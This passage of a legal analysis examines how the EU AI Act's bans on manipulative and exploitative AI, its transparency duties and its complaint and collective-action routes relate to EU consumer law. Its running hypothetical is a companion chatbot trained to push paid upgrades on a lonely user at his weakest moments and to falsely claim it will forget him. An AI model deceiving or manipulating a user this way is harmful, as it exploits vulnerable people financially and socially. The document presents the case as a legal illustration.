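- **Distorted behaviour.** The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It is enough that the system has this effect. However, the word "purposefully" leaves room for argument about a system that picks up manipulative tactics during training without anyone having planned it.
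- **Significant harm.** The decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so.

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that harmfully exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". As with the ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a), the system must distort behaviour and cause or risk significant harm, but it need not impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. A system that offers ruinous loans to people in extreme poverty could therefore break this ban even if it states the terms honestly.

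Bello y Villarino (2025), in *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement*, finds much of the ban on exploitation vague. The Act does not define exploitation or significant harm, and it is unclear what happens if a provider did not anticipate the effect of its system. Recital 29, which explains the two bans, settles some of this by stating that harm can be physical, psychological or financial and can accumulate over time, and that the company need not have intended it.

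The reference to financial harm is an improvement on the 2021 draft, but the price of the sad customer's headphones is still unlikely to count as significant.

The UCPD has no such threshold.

| | AI Act, manipulation | AI Act, exploitation | UCPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair practice |
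| Effect | A decision the person would not otherwise have made | Materially distorted behaviour | Likely to change an average consumer's transactional decision |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | None required |
| Who must comply | Provider and deployer | Provider and deployer | Trader |

A company that breaks one of these bans while selling to consumers will usually have breached the UCPD too, but many breaches of the UCPD are too minor for Article 5. Bello y Villarino says that the ban on exploitation should be "almost irrelevant" in consumer matters, at least in theory, because the UCPD already prohibits such practices whatever technology the trader uses. In practice, the AI Act also applies to the provider of the software, who may never deal with the consumer, and covers decisions unrelated to buying, such as how to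 vote.

### Example: a companion chatbot and a lonely user

A man moves to a new city and starts talking to a companion chatbot every evening. The app is free, but the company sells upgrades and has trained the chatbot to increase revenue. The software detects from his messages when he feels alone and offers him upgrades then, because that is when he is most likely to pay. When he hesitates, he gets a message falsely saying that the chatbot will forget him by morning without the memory upgrade. In six months he spends €3,000, falls into debt and stops seeing the few friends he has made.

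Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, mention reported benefits of apps like this for loneliness and mental health. The legal problem is therefore how the company uses the man's attachment to the chatbot, since the attachment is not a harm in itself.

The company has probably broken the ban on manipulation. The message about the memory is deceptive, and timing the offers to his loneliest moments may be manipulative too. If he would not otherwise have bought the upgrades, the ban's second element is met. His debt and isolation together could well be significant harm.

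The ban on exploitation may not apply, although it seems to fit the case even better. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans, loneliness is not a "specific" social or economic situation, because anyone can experience it. Bello y Villarino reads the ban more broadly, as also covering people who are vulnerable at a particular moment through a combination of factors such as personality and past addictions. One example of such exploitation is a system that uses the anniversaries of relatives' deaths to sell services.

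The broader reading better reflects what AI can do, since software can detect a weak moment unrelated to someone's age or income. But it is hard to reconcile with the wording of the ban, which names three causes of vulnerability. Neither reading binds the courts, but the man would have a stronger case if he were eighty or had just lost his job.

Suppose he buys only the memory upgrade, for €15. The company has deceived him in the same way, but he has not suffered significant harm. An authority could still act if the system is reasonably likely to cause such harm to other users, some of whom may have spent thousands. The UCPD does not require significant harm. The message is misleading if it is likely to persuade an average consumer to pay, and he could then seek a refund under national rules on remedies.

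### What a notice tells consumers

Under Article 50(1), a chatbot's users must learn that it is AI by the time of the first interaction, unless this is obvious.

This does not help the man with the companion app, who already knows he is talking to software. He does not know that the company has trained the app to sell to him when he is lonely, and Article 50(1) does not require the company to tell him.

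The notice is more useful when a customer could mistake the software for a person. A mother who asks in a shop's chat window whether a pushchair will fit in her car may want to measure the boot herself if she knows AI wrote the answer. She can also take a screenshot or shop elsewhere. But the Act does not entitle her to speak to a human. If the shop hides that she is dealing with AI, she can complain to an authority. She may also have a claim under the UCPD if the omission was likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy.

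The rules on AI-generated content are even less visible to consumers, because the marks that Article 50(2) requires are machine-readable (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Consumers will normally see nothing unless a website or app reads the mark and displays a label. A voluntary code of practice covers the marking (COBALT, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

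Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell people directly that they have used AI, but only for deepfakes and for text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Such text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

For example, a letting agency might advertise a holiday flat with a photograph in which AI has replaced the car park with a sea view. The picture is a deepfake because it resembles an existing place and would falsely appear authentic, so the agency must disclose that AI altered it. If AI also writes the description, the agency need not disclose that, because such an advertisement does not inform the public on a matter of public interest.

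In either case, the traveller who arrives to find a car park needs consumer law, and a small "AI-generated" label under the picture would not necessarily excuse the agency.

### Complaints, explanations and collective actions

The Act gives people three ways to respond to a breach or an adverse decision, but none of them leads directly to compensation.

Under Article 85, anyone who has grounds to believe that a company has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The man with the companion app would not have to show that the infringement affected him. According to the text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, the authority must take the complaint into account in its market surveillance, but Article 85 does not entitle him to a decision on his case. The GDPR is stronger because it lets people go to court if a data protection authority fails to handle their complaint.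 A company that breaks one of the Act's bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, but he would receive none of that money.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human made with the help of AI.

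A customer whose health insurer charges her more because of an AI risk score could use Article 86. Loan applicants gain less, because the article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive already entitles them to an explanation and a human review of automated credit assessments. The man with the companion app gains nothing, because nobody has made a decision about him that Article 86 covers. It is also doubtful whether anyone can rely on the article before December 2027, when the high-risk rules for the listed uses start to apply.

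An explanation can help a customer correct a mistake, such as counting a debt they have since repaid. But the deployer writes it, and the customer usually cannot check it against the software. Deana (2026), in *AI-related opportunities and risks for consumers' rights*, likewise sees enforcing transparency and fairness in high-risk systems as a continuing problem.

**Collective actions.** Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws that consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions. This is probably the most useful of the three for users of the companion app. An approved organisation could ask a court to stop the deceptive messages for everyone, without each user having to sue. But to recover users' money, it would have to show that other EU law or national law entitles them to it, because neither the AI Act nor the law on representative actions does.

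*The European Union's AI Act* (2025) also criticises the lack of adequate oversight and redress, and warns that the Act may deliver far less than it promises. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove some claims for harm caused by AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but covers losses such as injury and damage to property, not money that someone was manipulated into spending. The man would have to base a claim for his €3,000 on the UCPD or on national contract or tort law.

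### How the Act fits with consumer law

Article 2 keeps those other claims available. Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR in place, apart from special rules on using personal data to detect bias and to test AI under official supervision. The man can therefore still use the GDPR to request his chat history, which would be his best evidence. Article 2(9) leaves EU rules on consumer protection and product safety unaffected, so the company cannot defend a misleading message by showing that its chatbot complies with the AI Act.

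Article 2(9) mentions only EU legal acts, which leaves open whether member states may keep or adopt stricter rules on the practices the Act bans. In his chapter *EU Consumer Law and the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Ebers considers whether the bans pre-empt such rules and, more broadly, whether the Act sufficiently addresses consumers' interests.

Howells calls the relationship uncertain and asks whether any substantive consumer rules in the Act would be better placed in consumer law. Howells also expects well-advised technology companies to exploit even slight ambiguities.

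Devetzis and Samaras (2024), in *Consumer Protection Safeguards after the AI Act*, are more optimistic. They argue that the Act helps consumers more by clarifying vague legal concepts, which makes existing rights easier to apply, than by creating any new rights. The UCPD, for example, requires traders to act with "professional diligence". A court deciding whether that duty required a shop to tell customers about its chatbot could now look to Article 50.

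This is a plausible benefit, but a company could also use the Act to argue for a narrower reading of consumer law, claiming that manipulation without significant harm must be acceptable because legislators chose not to ban it. That argument should fail, because recital 29 describes the bans as complementary to the UCPD. Devetzis and Samaras's view also applies only to people who already have a claim under another law, so it does not answer the concern that the Act itself gives consumers little they can enforce.

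### Civil claims under Article 5(1)(b)

Bello y Villarino would give the courts a larger role. Whether a system exploits someone often depends on the details of the individual case, and public authorities cannot monitor hundreds or thousands of systems. Personalised advertising, for example, is difficult to monitor because an inspector who visits a website may see completely different advertisements from those shown to other users. Researchers in Australia therefore had to ask Facebook users to donate data about the advertisements they saw. They found that users were receiving advertisements for an offshore online casino that Australian law prohibits.

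The article argues that national courts should accept private lawsuits based on the AI Act, because an EU regulation can apply directly between private parties. It acknowledges that most German scholars who have discussed a similar idea in copyright law seem to reject it.

Case law is mixed on whether private parties can sue over breaches of EU rules. In *Muñoz* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice held that a fruit trader could sue a competitor for breaching an EU regulation on grape quality, although the regulation did not expressly provide for such claims. In *Schmitt* (2017), which concerned defective breast implants, the court left it to national law whether a patient could claim damages from the body that had certified the manufacturer's quality system. *Schmitt* is closer to the AI Act because it involved product safety rules and an injured consumer.

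Bello y Villarino's main proposal is more modest. Authorities that enforce the AI Act could follow civil cases about exploitation and use them as a reason to investigate. The proposal draws on a Spanish law of 1908 under which courts can annul loans with excessive interest, so that the borrower repays only the principal, and a lender who loses three such cases must pay a fine. The article does not go as far as recommending that individuals enforce Article 5(1)(b) directly, because this could distort the market.

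Under such a system, a few users of the companion app who won refunds under ordinary consumer or contract law could trigger an investigation of the whole service. This would not require a new right to compensation, and it would give authorities evidence they could hardly collect themselves. But courts have no benchmark for how hard a chatbot may press a lonely person to buy, whereas they can compare an interest rate with the normal market rate. The system would also depend on people being willing to sue over small sums.
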